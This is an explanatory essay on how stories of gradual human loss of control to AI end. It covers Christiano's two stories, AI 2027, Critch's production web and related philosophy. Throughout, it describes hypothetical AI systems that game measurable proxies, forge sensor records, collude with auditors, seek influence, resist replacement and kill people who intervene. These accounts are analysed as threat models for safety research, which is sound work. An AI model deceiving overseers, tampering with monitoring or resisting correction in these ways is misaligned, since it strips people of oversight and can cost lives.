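# How stories of gradual loss of control to AI end for humanity

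## What is a story of gradual loss of control, and how can it end?

In a story of gradual loss of control, humanity loses control of its future to artificial intelligence step by step, with no single decisive event. Companies hand purchasing and hiring to AI systems because the systems do the work better. Governments follow with tax collection, policing and defence. Each handover makes sense to the people who approve it, but after enough handovers nobody can steer the system as a whole. The best-known accounts are two stories by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, from 2019 and 2021; the AI researcher Andrew Critch's "production web", an economy of automated companies that needs no human input; the 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment* by Jan Kulveit and co-authors; and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's work on accumulative risk.

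These authors explain at length how people lose influence. They say less about what happens to those people afterwards, and they disagree about it.

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system, or an institution, does what the people it serves want. A financial adviser who earns commission on certain funds is imperfectly aligned with her clients. Most of her advice may be sound, but some of it will cost them money. Misalignment often starts with a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. For example, reported crime is a proxy for actual crime. It falls when there are fewer burglaries, but also when victims stop calling the police.

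A multipolar world contains many competing AI systems, firms or states, with none dominant. Competition can force each of them to act against its own judgment, as when a stallholder in a crowded fish market has to match a going price they think is ruinous. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Its speed matters because a slower takeoff leaves people more time to respond.

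Disempowerment is the loss of people's ability to command resources or influence outcomes, and it can be relative or absolute. A company founder whose stake shrinks from 60 per cent to 2 per cent as investors buy in has suffered relative disempowerment, because she can no longer win a vote even though she may be richer than ever. A tenant farmer who loses the field and then cannot buy food has suffered absolute disempowerment.

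### A story that dates its deaths

For contrast, take a scenario that leaves nothing open. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, narrated the arrival of superhuman AI almost month by month and wrote two endings. In the "race" ending, an AI named Consensus-1 runs a robot economy that has filled the land set aside for it, and people are in the way. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen quiet-spreading biological weapons in major cities, lets them infect almost everyone, and then triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours. Drones kill the few who were in bunkers or submarines. (The authors added a note in November 2025 that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level general AI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.)

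Up to 2030, much of this ending could pass for a gradual story. The AI gives excellent advice, lobbies, trades favours and gains permissions. The ending differs from a gradual story in its last step, which involves a weapon and happens on a specific date.

### Catastrophe without a death toll

A loss of human influence can be called a catastrophe even if nobody kills people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk in *Existential Risks* (2002) as one whose bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Gradual stories fall under the second half of that definition.

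Bostrom arrived at this by grading risks by how many people they affect and how badly. The worst grade, "terminal", includes harms that victims survive, such as a lifetime in prison for one person or permanent enslavement for a people. A humanity that lives on but can never again shape its own future would suffer the same kind of harm at the scale of the species. The loss has to be permanent. Bostrom counted a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years as endurable, however horrible, because humanity could eventually recover from it.

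Bostrom also classified existential disasters by how they unfold, and two of his terms are still used. A "bang" is a relatively sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate, that wipes out intelligent life from Earth. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilization (one whose members have far greater abilities than present humans) arises and then evolves, gradually but irrevocably, until the things we value have disappeared or survive only in traces.

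Bostrom's 2002 scheme has no category made for gradual loss of control to AI. *AI 2027* fits among his "bangs", which include a badly programmed superintelligence that annihilates humankind. The gradual stories fit his "whimpers" only loosely, because a whimper begins after a posthuman civilization already exists, whereas the people in these stories are ordinary people who lose their place to machines. His "crunch", in which human life continues but humanity never gets to develop further, seems closer. But his examples are exhausted resources, a stagnant world government and stalled technology, and none of them resembles a booming machine economy with people living at its edges.

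The philosopher Toby Ord later classified existential catastrophes differently. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which can leave behind a world without humans, a world without civilization, or an unrecoverable dystopia in which civilization is intact but has little or no value. He then asks how many of a dystopia's inhabitants want it. Sometimes nobody does. The Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *Dystopia* illustrates this with a thought experiment by the writer Scott Alexander, in which one rule requires everyone to give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and a second requires everyone to unite to kill anybody who breaks either rule. Every citizen hates the arrangement, but it lasts because no one can safely be the first to stop. A multipolar gradual story has something of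 this structure, since firms and states hand over one more decision to AI because their rivals have done so, and none of them can safely hold back alone.

It is harder to say whether a comfortable but powerless humanity belongs among these outcomes, because a world of healthy, entertained, well-fed people is not obviously one of "little or no value". The *Dystopia* entry notes that the answer depends on the moral theory, and that a classical utilitarian might count even a world that permanently gave everyone the life of today's most privileged citizens as a dystopia, because so much more was attainable.

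In *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) split the argument for such a risk into six premises. The fifth is that AI systems permanently disempower more or less all of humanity, and the sixth is that this is an existential catastrophe. He kept the two separate because someone who expects the AI systems to build a good future could accept the fifth and reject the sixth. Carlsmith does not share that optimism, but the sixth premise still needs its own defence.

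Whether gradual loss of control counts as a catastrophe also depends on how catastrophe is defined. One definition is a loss of humanity's potential, meaning the value of the best future still open to it. But Carlsmith points out that a very good future stays open as long as the ruling AI systems could choose it, however unlikely that is, so a powerless humanity may have lost no potential at all. Another definition is a steep fall in the expected value of the future, but this would also count bad news, such as learning that the universe is much smaller than astronomers thought. Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* surveys the same choice between potential and expected value. The expected-value definition fits gradual stories more naturally, because they are about people who must hope for good treatment they can no longer secure.

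### Extinction, survival and what each has to prove

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates the outcomes more carefully than the older definitions do, into human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilization, and permanent human disempowerment. The paper is conceptual and gives no probabilities, but it is useful for showing which claims need separate support.

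Extinction, in the strict sense, means that no member of *Homo sapiens* is left alive. A disaster that kills billions is not extinction if anyone survives, even if the survivors are too few to sustain a population. Worldwide disruption does not imply the collapse of civilization, and collapse does not imply extinction, because people live in many places, depend on infrastructure to different degrees and can adapt. An author who shows that AI could wreck every major institution on Earth must therefore still explain how the remaining people die. Living in many places protects people best against a disaster that strikes once and passes. It protects them less against an industry that keeps expanding, as in *AI 2027*, where factories and solar panels reach the prairies and the icecaps before the killing starts.

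Survivors are permanently disempowered if they have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilization and have no realistic way to regain it. Influence here means the practical ability, through working institutions, to set important objectives, challenge decisions and change the arrangements under which AI operates. People can have this ability without supervising every machine. A country that cannot run its hospitals without AI is dependent, but it meets neither condition if it can still replace the system or rewrite the rules.

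The second condition is demanding, because a century of powerlessness would not satisfy it if people could still recover in the next. A reader who doubts the case for extinction would therefore still need an argument to conclude that people will survive without power, since that is also a claim about all future time.

Sienicki and Sienicki add a piece of bookkeeping that matters for gradual stories. Let E be the event that one of the three outcomes occurs, and C the event of a civilization-scale catastrophe caused by AI. Then

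P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not C).

The second term includes disempowerment through slow delegation, without any disaster. Anyone who estimates the danger of AI by adding up possible disasters sets that term to zero, perhaps without noticing.

For comparing the stories, material conditions matter as well, and the three-way division leaves them out. Sienicki and Sienicki allow that permanently disempowered people might be prosperous, but they have no separate category for people who are powerless and poor. Four endings cover the ground:

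- Extinction: no humans remain.
- Marginal survival in want: people live on indefinitely with little or no say over the world, and struggle to meet basic needs.
- Comfortable survival without power: people have equally little say, and live well.
- An ending left unstated: the author describes the loss of control and stops, or names several outcomes without choosing.

Unlike the other three, the last of these describes the text rather than the world in it. I include it because where a story stops can change how readers classify it. If *AI 2027* had ended in December 2029, a reader would have classed it as comfortable survival without power. By then, most diseases have cures, poverty has ended, and people whose work no longer matters receive a luxurious basic income. The AI releases its biological weapons about half a year later.

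### When control goes, when it cannot come back, and when people die

*AI 2027* distinguishes when humans lose their last plausible chance to control their future, when they lose control in the everyday sense, and when they die. It names December 2027 as probably the last month in which they had that chance. Officials are still making the decisions then, and could probably still shut the AI down if they tried. By mid-2028 the authorities almost always accept the AI's recommendations, and in 2029 leaders lead in appearance only. The deaths follow in mid-2030, about two and a half years after the last real chance to prevent them.

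Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, had argued for this separation years earlier in *The date of AI Takeover* (2020). The paper holds that the date that matters is the point of no return, the day on which people working to reduce the risk lose the ability to reduce it much. That day may come years before any AI holds visible power. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, it comes without any conquest, because fairly weak and narrow AI systems have spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down. Bostrom made a similar point about whimpers, which may take a very long time to play out even though early choices determine whether they happen.

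A point of no return always depends on what a particular actor can do, though. A government that can order data centres to close reaches it later than a few researchers who can only publish warnings. Kokotajlo also allowed that influence might decline over several years, and that the decline might have already begun. In that case, no single day marks the point of no return, as is usual in stories of gradual loss of control.

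Sienicki and Sienicki use two quantities: the influence people have at a given time, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the probability that, once a dangerous process is under way, people avoid losing their influence for good. Either can change without the other. To use invented numbers, a society at 0.2 on the first and 0.9 on the second has given up much of its influence but could very probably take it back. If the values are instead 0.9 and 0.1, the society still looks firmly in charge but very probably won't stay that way. *AI 2027* puts its officials in roughly that position at the end of 2027. By contrast, in the slow delegation that Sienicki and Sienicki describe, influence erodes first and the means of restoring it disappear later.

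The answer to the third question may not be a date, because people could live on without power, each dying in the ordinary way while humanity survives. An estimate of the risk can also leave open whether people survive. Carlsmith first put the chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and had raised it to more than 10 per cent by May 2022. That figure includes worlds where the disempowered are dead and worlds where they are alive, because none of the six premises behind it specifies whether they survive.

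## What becomes of people when institutions pursue measurable proxies?

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019), the earliest of the main gradual stories, starts with the limits of trial and error. Its example is getting a man called Bob to vote for a candidate called Alice. A campaigner can test many pitches and keep the ones that work, or build a model of Bob's behaviour and search it for whatever would sway him. Both methods depend on getting a clear result soon, which an election provides. It is much harder to use them to help Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good. The helper has to understand what sound political judgment involves well enough to interpret later evidence.

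Machine learning is trial and error on a vast scale, so Christiano expects it to improve persuasion far faster than it improves ways of helping people think. It is also easier to raise people's reported satisfaction than to help them live well, and easier to increase someone's wealth on paper than their real control over resources. Institutions already favour goals they can measure, and AI would strengthen that tendency. People still shape society's future, to some extent, by thinking and talking about what they want. In Part I of the story, this influence weakens until measurable goals determine society's direction.

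### Four institutions and their proxies

In Christiano's story, companies serve customers as measured by profit, which they eventually earn mostly through manipulation, regulatory capture, extortion and theft. Investors in these companies try to use their returns to change the world, but their advisers manipulate them into believing they have had an effect. Legislators back laws that seem to address real problems. Eventually the surest way to keep up that impression is to damage voters' ability to perceive problems and to give them ever more convincing accounts of where the world is going.

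His remaining example is law enforcement. Suppose a city police force hands its planning to an AI system and scores the system on complaints and on surveys of how safe people feel. At first the system sends patrols to the streets where burglars are busy, and complaints fall because there are fewer burglaries. When those gains run out, the system keeps searching for ways to lower the number of complaints. It introduces a complaint form that takes two hours to fill in, and later a phone call that leaves the complainant worried about her residence permit. Nobody at the station has to plan any of this. The form and the phone call are only illustrations, but Christiano himself describes a force that ends up creating a false sense of security, hiding its failures, suppressing complaints, and coercing and manipulating citizens.

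Measurable proxies have already distorted police work to some extent. *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020), a post meant to fill in what Part I leaves vague, describes CompStat, a system that American police departments use to track crime and police activity. The figures affect officers' pay and promotion. Cities became much safer at first. Then officers began to under-report crimes, which kept the crime rate down, and to target people of the same race and age as known offenders, which kept the activity figures up. In New York one year, reported crime fell by 80 per cent, while officers in interviews put the real fall at around 40. Clarke took these numbers from a podcast, so they are best read as an illustration. Still, by the officers' estimate, about half of the reported fall was real, which helps explain why a department would keep using such a system.

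### Why the repairs work, and then stop working

People in Part I notice when a proxy has gone wrong, and for a while they fix the problem by choosing a better proxy and banning the worst abuses. In the police example, the city might replace the complaint count with a survey of crime victims and forbid the police to contact anyone who complains.

Every such repair needs someone who understands how the last arrangement failed. As the system grows more complicated, Christiano argues, that becomes too hard for unaided human reasoning, and repair is also left to trial and error. An AI system now looks for faulty proxies, and its owners have to score it on something, perhaps the number of faults it reports and resolves. That number is also a proxy, so the same problem recurs, possibly over a longer timescale. Eventually, millions of systems pursuing simple goals oppose large attempts at reform,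 because a real reform would worsen many of their scores.

There may be no point at which people agree that things have gone badly wrong. Much of the public vaguely senses a problem, and populist movements demand change but mostly aim at the wrong targets. A few states may slow down, but they then fall behind economically and militarily. They also look poor beside their neighbours, because the system optimises partly for looking prosperous.

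Educated people sincerely disagree about whether something is going wrong, because people do get richer for a while. The forces taking control away from them resemble things they have lived with for decades, such as corporate lobbying. A reasonable person can also ask whether these AI systems' purposes are much worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. Clarke adds that arguments are easier to make with clear measures to cite. The police chief can point to ten years of falling crime figures, while a retired detective who thinks the city has become a worse place to live can offer only her impression.

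### "By the time we spread through the stars"

Christiano says the most about humanity's fate in the last sentence of Part I, where he writes that by the time "we spread through the stars", "our current values are just one of ...", and a fairly weak one.

Nobody dies in this sentence or anywhere else in Part I, and the natural reading is that humanity survives for a very long time. Everywhere else in Part I, "we" means the people who design the proxies, get richer and lose control, and the word probably keeps that meaning in the last line. If "we" instead meant civilization in a loose sense, with machines as its members, the sentence would allow for a universe without people.

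Human values still count for something in this sentence, whereas in the one before it humanity ultimately loses any real ability to influence its society's path. The two are compatible if people can win an occasional concession but never set the direction. Either way, the ending counts as survival without power. It is unclear whether that survival is comfortable, because Christiano says that people get richer "for a while" but not what happens afterwards. He later called this sentence the "worst offender" in a misleading part of the story, because he expected AI to take over by force not long after.

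### Part II, where the machines want influence

The AI systems of Part I pursue bad proxies. In Part II, some of them seek influence, either for its own sake or to serve another goal that nobody gave them. Christiano argues that training can select for such systems, because it tries out a huge number of ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. A system that seeks influence will score well, because doing its job well is how it gets more responsibility. He admits he doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. Many different goals would lead to influence-seeking, which is a reason to worry, but training changes systems gradually, so it might arrive at roughly the right goal before they are sophisticated enough to behave well just to gain an advantage.

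AI systems that seek power are hard to remove once present. If people give more responsibility to whichever AI seems nice, seeming nice becomes the best strategy for an AI that seeks power. Any effective watchdog would have to out-think the systems it watches, so it would probably be an AI too, and it might also seek power.

At first the failures are local. An automated company runs off with the money. When someone discovers the police system's bad behaviour and tries to replace it, the system starts seizing resources and defending itself. Eventually society depends so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed at once. Influence-seeking systems then have less reason to behave, because they can expect to hold more power after a collapse than before it. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack sets off the first failures, which push other systems into conditions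 they weren't trained for. One commenter on *What failure looks like* objected that the most influential systems would also lose the most from a collapse, and so would have reason to police one another.

Christiano also describes a version without a visible catastrophe, a "bloodless revolution". Armies, ministries and police forces have become so automated that the people nominally in charge give instructions to a machine they don't understand. A general issues an order and nothing happens. She calls for an emergency response, but the response depends on the same machinery. In the police example, the mayor dismisses the chief, and the patrols carry on as before.

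Part II is much more violent than Part I, with "lots of obvious destruction" in its main version, but it still gives no death toll. It ends with powerful systems that people can't get rid of, and doesn't describe how those systems then treat people.

### The 2021 story and its honest record

Christiano's next story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), puts the same concern about proxies in a more competent society. Outer alignment is about whether engineers reward the right goal, and inner alignment is about whether the trained system adopts the goal they reward. In this story inner alignment is a surprisingly small problem, so the machines pursue roughly what their training rewarded. Christiano says he made alignment harder, society more capable and the outcome worse than he expected, and he guessed that the story lay around the 10th to 20th percentile on each count.

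The story opens with a boom in which machine learning systems run factories, warehouses and construction, invest the money, and design the next generation of systems. The people involved can follow all this at first, but soon nobody can tell why one factory design is better than another or what the robots inside are doing, so they judge plans by their results. The company pays its shareholders, the numbers in the savings account go up, and the war games show that American cities are safe.

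An AI system that people judge only by results can gain by faking them, and the early systems do. An AI financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report a strong quarter without the revenue to support it. In one war game, the drones let the enemy take a city as long as they can corrupt the messages coming out of it to make all seem well.

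People fix these failures properly. They penalise the adviser if a fraud comes to light years later, score the factory on its corrected accounts, and check on the city by satellite. They also audit the auditors and install so many cameras that anyone who tampers with one will be recorded by a hundred others. The AI systems learn that this month's figures are only a clue to what counts, which includes whether anything looks suspicious next year.

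Under these rules, the police force from the 2019 story would not benefit from its phone calls. A later inquiry would uncover any suppressed complaint, and the AI system running the force would lose more from that than it had gained from one month with few complaints. Its best way to score well would be to prevent burglaries.

Drones then become capable of theft, kidnapping and extortion that nobody can trace to an owner, so every city needs automated defences. Christiano notes that the situation never becomes as terrifying as it might, because people work hard on the problem beforehand. New rules and surveillance make it possible to hold someone responsible for each attack. In effect, harm to people now lowers the score of every AI in the world. AI systems also build and maintain the enforcement machinery, which no human understands. People know only that there are many more cameras, that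 the bookkeeping is complicated, and that they are safe. They likewise judge the treaties between states by the fact that nobody is dying.

For much of this period people can still shut everything down, but no country can do so alone without becoming militarily irrelevant. People also have little reason to want to, because they live in beautiful new homes and are healthier, better educated and happier by every measure they have.

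In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano said that he couldn't explain what goes on in an Amazon warehouse today, and that living like this isn't inherently bad. He trusts someone to make the decisions in a way that serves goals he likes. In the 2021 story, people gradually lose every means of checking whether that trust is still justified. Watchdogs give useful warnings for a time, but later people can't tell real warnings from bogus ones. One AI auditor reports that there is no problem, and another, trained to be more sceptical, always reports a problem that it can't demonstrate in terms a person would understand. Inspectors who take a factory apart find huge numbers of components and can't tell whether it makes widgets or weapons.

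A disaster that would appear on camera is now almost impossible, because the machines would predict and prevent it, but unrecorded disasters can still happen. Machines insert security flaws into some sensors and destroy others too quickly for anyone to notice. They seize the data centres and permanently replace the training data with images of perfect news. They stop or kill the people who try to intervene. By the machines' measure everything is now perfect, but the people are "either dead or totally disempowered".

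Christiano doubts that experts would be surprised by then. Any new sensor a machine designed would have to be good by some measure people already had. Real improvement would depend on people thinking of new ways for things to go wrong, and they would have become too slow at this to keep up with the automated world.

### Why the record doesn't settle who lives

Christiano says "either dead or totally disempowered" without saying which. Within this story there is a reason for that, which some notation makes clear. Let w be a complete state of the world, R(w) everything the sensors record about it, and V the value a machine places on a record. The machine then ranks states of the world by V(R(w)). We can compare a world w₁, in which a city's residents are alive, with a world w₂, in which they are dead.

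While the sensors work, R(w₁) and R(w₂) are very different. Dead residents show up on cameras, in hospital files and in next year's inquiry, so a machine with this goal will go to great lengths to protect them. After the machines take over the sensors, both worlds can produce the same pictures of contented streets. Then

R(w₁) = R(w₂), and therefore V(R(w₁)) = V(R(w₂)).

The goal is the same as before, but it no longer gives the machine any reason to prefer living residents to dead ones.

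In the 2019 story, the police force begins deceiving and coercing residents as soon as that becomes the easiest way to reduce complaints, and things gradually get worse while people go on living in the city. In the 2021 story, by contrast, the force protects residents well for years, perhaps better than any force in history. It loses its reason to protect them only when forging records becomes easier and safer than keeping the streets peaceful, and by then residents have no way other than those records to find out what is happening.

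A system that is indifferent between two outcomes will choose on other grounds, such as effort or risk. A sleeping resident who has noticed nothing poses no threat to the false record, but an engineer taking a replacement drive to a data centre does, and killing her may be the simplest way to stop her. The deaths in *Another (outer) alignment failure story* are consistent with this, since the people at risk are those who would interfere. Unlike Part I, the 2021 story includes killing, but it does not say that everyone dies. When a reader asked how bad he meant the ending to be, Christiano replied that one of two outcomes was most likely. Either the machines kill people incidentally while seizing the sensors, since that is probably the easiest way to deal with them, or they set aside a negligible fraction of their resources to keep people alive and happy, but without power. He doesn't choose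 between the two, so of the four endings in the previous section, his still falls under the one left unstated.

Christiano also considered machines that had learned slightly different goals. One machine's goal might involve only the data reaching its own copy. It would then need to seize its own hardware but could leave most of the world's sensors alone. Another might have an unrelated goal and have behaved well only to gain power. It would not need to fake the news as long as people couldn't take back the resources it controlled. He expected failure to come somewhat earlier in these versions. Both machines need people to be unable to interfere, whether because they are dead or because they are alive but powerless.

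A slower transition would also change the story. Christiano guessed that the world might take 3 to 30 years to go from "kind of weird" to completely transformed by AI, and he wrote the story for about 3. If it took much longer, people would have time to solve the problem. He also thought the society in his story might be too competent. In a messier version, AI systems commit fraud and theft everywhere from early on, and civilization collapses as the means of correcting them break down.

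### What would make the loss permanent

Since nobody dies in Part I, it counts as an existential catastrophe only if the loss of influence lasts. Clarke made this point in 2020 and proposed five mechanisms that could keep a world of bad proxies in place.

Competition puts any actor that gives up AI alone at a disadvantage. Clarke's example is American police departments that keep using crime-prediction software that is biased against people of colour. A chief who dropped the software might see reported crime rise and her career suffer. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, questioned the example in a comment. He wasn't sure that people, on reflection, would choose higher crime with biased humans over lower crime with a biased algorithm. Clarke accepted the point, but added that adopting such software might entrench it and set a precedent for using more capable systems later.

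Clarke's second mechanism is regulatory capture, in which those who profit from the AI systems lobby against restrictions. The third is the honest disagreement Christiano describes, which makes it even harder for people to act together.

The fourth is dependency. Clarke asks what would happen if research showed that electricity was making humanity's long-term future worse. People would modify the grid and attack the research, but they would be very unlikely to switch off the power. Dependence on AI could be deeper. Once AI systems do the work of doctors and lawyers, society will close most medical and law schools, and after a generation few people would be able to do that work.

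The last mechanism is opposition from the AI systems. Some of it would be a side effect of their success, because people who saw good figures would think nothing needed fixing. The systems could also resist deliberately, to an extent that would depend on what they could plan. A police AI that only tries to minimise complaints by the end of the day won't launch a campaign to change public attitudes, though it might offer better protection to people who don't complain. A more general system could divide its opponents, undermine their leaders, or cut funding for research into AI that pursues hard-to-measure goals.

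According to Clarke, competition, capture and disagreement explain why people would go on relying on these systems, while dependency and opposition explain why they might never recover control. Dependency alone looks too weak to explain this. People who can't give up AI might still be able to improve bad AI, just as a country that can't live without electricity can still replace a dangerous power station. For the loss to be permanent, something has to prevent that improvement, and of the five factors, only opposition from AI systems clearly could. That brings Part I closer to Part II than its gentle ending suggests, since a system that resists correction has a reason to act against the people trying to correct it.

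Clarke found three precedents, including climate change and the spread of farming. Climate change shows the effects of competition, lobbying and doubt, although its lasting damage comes from physical processes. Five oil companies spent €251 million on lobbying the European Union from 2010. Farming spread even though it arguably made people less healthy for thousands of years. Farming communities grew larger than their neighbours and then could not return to foraging, because it could no longer feed them and they had lost the skills.

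Clarke's closest parallel is the colonisation of New Zealand. In 1769 the Māori were the only people there. Individual tribes gained from trading land for guns and tools, and tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars. Around 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi, knowing that it would bring more settlers. In 1848 alone, the British bought over 30 per cent of the country for about NZ$225,000 in today's money. Once established, they broke agreements, confiscated land and went to war. Clarke concludes that for the past 150 years Māori values have been only one influence on the country's future, and not an especially strong one. Christiano describes humanity among the stars in almost the same way.

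Clarke called this evidence far from decisive. A loss lasting 150 years is very long but not permanent. The precedents are mixed on survival. The Māori survived as a people, though they lost most of their power and wars killed many of them. Foragers often fared worse, as farming societies displaced or eliminated them. In a world of AI-run institutions, people who stayed outside the new economy would be in something like the foragers' position.

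### How bad the lasting world could be

Clarke also asked what kind of world would become permanent, and sketched four possibilities. In the worst, humans become so much weaker than AI systems that they slowly go extinct, as insect species do today, without anyone setting out to kill them. In another, people have overcome disease and ageing but have no real freedom, and spend their lives in addictive, unrewarding virtual worlds. The other two are better than the present. In one, human values keep a small influence, and people use perhaps 1 per cent of the resources humanity could have reached in space. In the other, people correct the proxies well enough along the way that AI systems give them fairly worthwhile lives. Clarke thought Christiano had the 1 per cent world in mind, but couldn't see why it should be the most likely.

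Donald Hobson, commenting on the post, thought even the slow extinction was too mild. Hobson argued that machines pursuing almost any easily measured goal hard enough would produce a world nothing like the present one. A law-enforcement AI could start by improving education and reducing lead pollution, and end by rewiring people's brains so that they always obey the law. In Hobson's view, living humans are a very particular arrangement of matter and will persist only if some system aims to keep them. Hobson allowed that people might still be around for decades before they disappeared.

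The argument's strength depends on the proxy. A police force scored only on the number of crimes would score best in an empty city. One scored on how safe residents say they feel would need residents to answer the survey, unless it learned to forge their answers.

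## How does the production web end in human extinction?

Christiano leaves open whether people survive in his stories, but Andrew Critch says at the start of *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) that humanity dies out in his, and that no single person or machine causes it. The best known of Critch's stories is the production web, which describes an economy of automated companies.

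### The 2021 story

The story begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing software companies use it to build "management assistants", which read a company's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that an assistant can also direct their staff and settle office quarrels, so they hand over almost all of their work to it. In some companies it replaces the chief executive too.

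Companies that hold back from automating start to lose business. A builder who needs girders by Friday might ask two steelmakers for a quote. One steelmaker's software replies within a second with a price, a delivery slot and two cheaper alternatives. At the other, a sales manager promises to ring back after lunch. Even if the second firm makes better steel, it will soon have to buy the software or close.

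The automated firms increasingly trade with one another. Companies in materials, property, construction and utilities deal with a new kind of "precision manufacturer", whose robots can build almost anything given materials, a site, some 3D printers and electricity. Together these firms can supply one another with everything they need. One of them develops an "engineer assistant", which writes software, including upgrades to the management assistant. Within a few years, robots and software replace all the human workers at most of these firms, and the workers retire on very generous terms.

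So far, hardly anyone has grounds for complaint, because the firms sell people a huge range of goods at very low prices. The low prices also protect the firms in court, because antitrust law's consumer welfare standard requires prosecutors to show harm to customers, who are doing very well. Regulators can't see much of what the firms do. Human-run banks are too slow for the firms, so they switch to purely digital currencies, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. Even the firms' board members can't tell whether the firms are serving people or only appeasing them.

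Each firm's objective can be loosely described as maximising production in its sector, but it is actually a large, opaque network of parameters that engineers tuned for productive business practices in the early days of the boom. People eventually become certain that these objectives are incompatible with long-term human survival. By then nobody can stop the firms, because their facilities are everywhere, well defended and deeply tied to people's basic needs. Since the firms no longer have to appease anyone, less and less of what they do benefits people. Farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen, which people need and machines don't, gradually disappear "until humans can no longer survive".

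### Changing who goes first

Critch calls this version 1a and gives three other versions of the story. In version 1b, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. Software that writes code comes first, then automated negotiation, and finally a program that decides what to build next.

In version 1c, the banks keep up by automating themselves, and governments demand regular reports on what the firms spend and how society benefits. Some countries relax these rules to attract firms, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then either relax their rules too or lose importance. Some people ask officials to shut the web down, but governments can't find a way to do it without a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them to survive.

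Version 1d is much faster, and people lose control within about two years. A company called CoinMart launches a digital currency and releases free bargaining software, which developers use to build decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), businesses that run as software without managers. Five exist by day 30. By day 150 they have deals with almost every major company, partly because some of them run anonymous news sites that leak true information when it helps them. One DAO buys control of property companies and gives away solar-powered homes, 10,000 a day at first and 100,000 a day by the end of the year. It also sets up robotic farms to feed people. People generally feel that humanity has won the lottery. Early in the second year, a DAO persuades every nuclear power to disarm, in part by sending armed drones to visit some of the leaders.

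Three DAOs then begin to cover the Earth with factories that build more factories. Each takes about six hours to assemble and leads to five more every day until its resources run out. Even if each factory lasted only one day, a single one would have 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, successors on the tenth day. This is the only version in which a reader can easily picture what happens to the farmland, because factories are built on it.

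All four versions end with the same sentence, the one about farmland, water and oxygen.

### A group walking to a restaurant

Critch changes the details of the story and keeps the ending because he wants to show that the details don't cause it. He thinks the cause is a robust agent-agnostic process, one that keeps going whichever agents carry out its steps. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one person, the others keep walking and that person catches up. It is agent-agnostic because whoever is in front chooses the way, and different people are in front at different times. Someone who wants to keep one member of the group away from that restaurant may find it easier to talk the whole group out of going.

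Competitive pressure to produce drives the production web. Critch describes this pressure as a control loop, and it works a little like a thermostat. Whenever a slow way of producing something survives, a faster rival takes its customers. Machines may replace managers before or after engineers. Banks may automate or lose their business to automated competitors. In each case, machines end up doing the work at machine speed.

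This is why he doubts that fixing one company would be enough. Suppose the slower steelmaker installs an AI system that cares about people, and the system refuses to dump waste in the river. Its steel costs slightly more, so the builders' software buys elsewhere. Either the company shrinks and a competitor's waste fills the river, or the company starts dumping waste too. Saving the river requires changing the terms on which all steelmakers compete, for example with a pollution law.

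Critch thinks it is valuable to give individual AI systems strong preferences against human extinction and to reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level, though he says more work is needed to establish what that level is. He also thinks some processes of this kind could be beneficial. For example, he endorses a proposal for a market in which firms compete to supply good regulation, because such a market could keep protecting people no matter which firms were in it.

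One reviewer of *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* assigned it to everyone they mentored, but questioned its assumption that a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change available. Big companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can turn against a product. Weaker pressure to be efficient would give people more time to change the rules, which could change how the story ends. Another reviewer thought the post drew attention away from the larger danger of AI agents with their own aims.

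### An economy without customers

The closest of the several forerunners Critch credits is Scott Alexander's essay *Ascended Economy?* (2016), which imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to improve the world, the workers are supporting their families, and the chief executive wants a very big yacht. At the end of the chain, a mother drives her child to soccer practice. The company then replaces the inventor with a design algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with a program. An automated fund buys the shares, and the batteries go into lorries that carry raw materials to other automated companies. Each step is good for profits, but by the end the company no longer serves any human purpose.

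Alexander was unsure that this could happen. In the smallest such economy he could think of, one company buys steel and makes mining robots, and another buys mining robots and makes steel. They could trade forever. But the first companies in any economy have to sell to people, and the next ones sell to those companies, so every chain of customers should lead back to a person. Nobody has a reason to pay for a closed loop, so one would have to form by accident.

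One possible accident is drift. If a hundred layers of companies separate a mine from any human customer, and each layer's goal differs slightly from the next's, the mine could end up serving a purpose that no person has. If each layer preserved, say, 99 per cent of the purpose it received, about 37 per cent (0.99¹⁰⁰) would be left after a hundred layers.

The production web's loop forms by another kind of accident. Fast companies prefer fast trading partners, so nobody has to intend it. But Alexander had a second doubt, about ownership. Someone had to invest in the first company, so he expected people to remain the stockholders of last resort, however many automated funds stood between them and the companies. The 2021 story includes worried, overwhelmed board members but doesn't explain why they can't dismiss the management or collect the profits.

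Critch explained part of this in a reply to critics of the story. At first the automated chief executive meets regularly with the board, which corrects its course. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the chief executive to act without them. The chief executive may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. The boards regret doing this, and each wishes the others would stop, but no one manages to arrange a general agreement. In this account the chief executive never rebels, because it is following the board's instructions.

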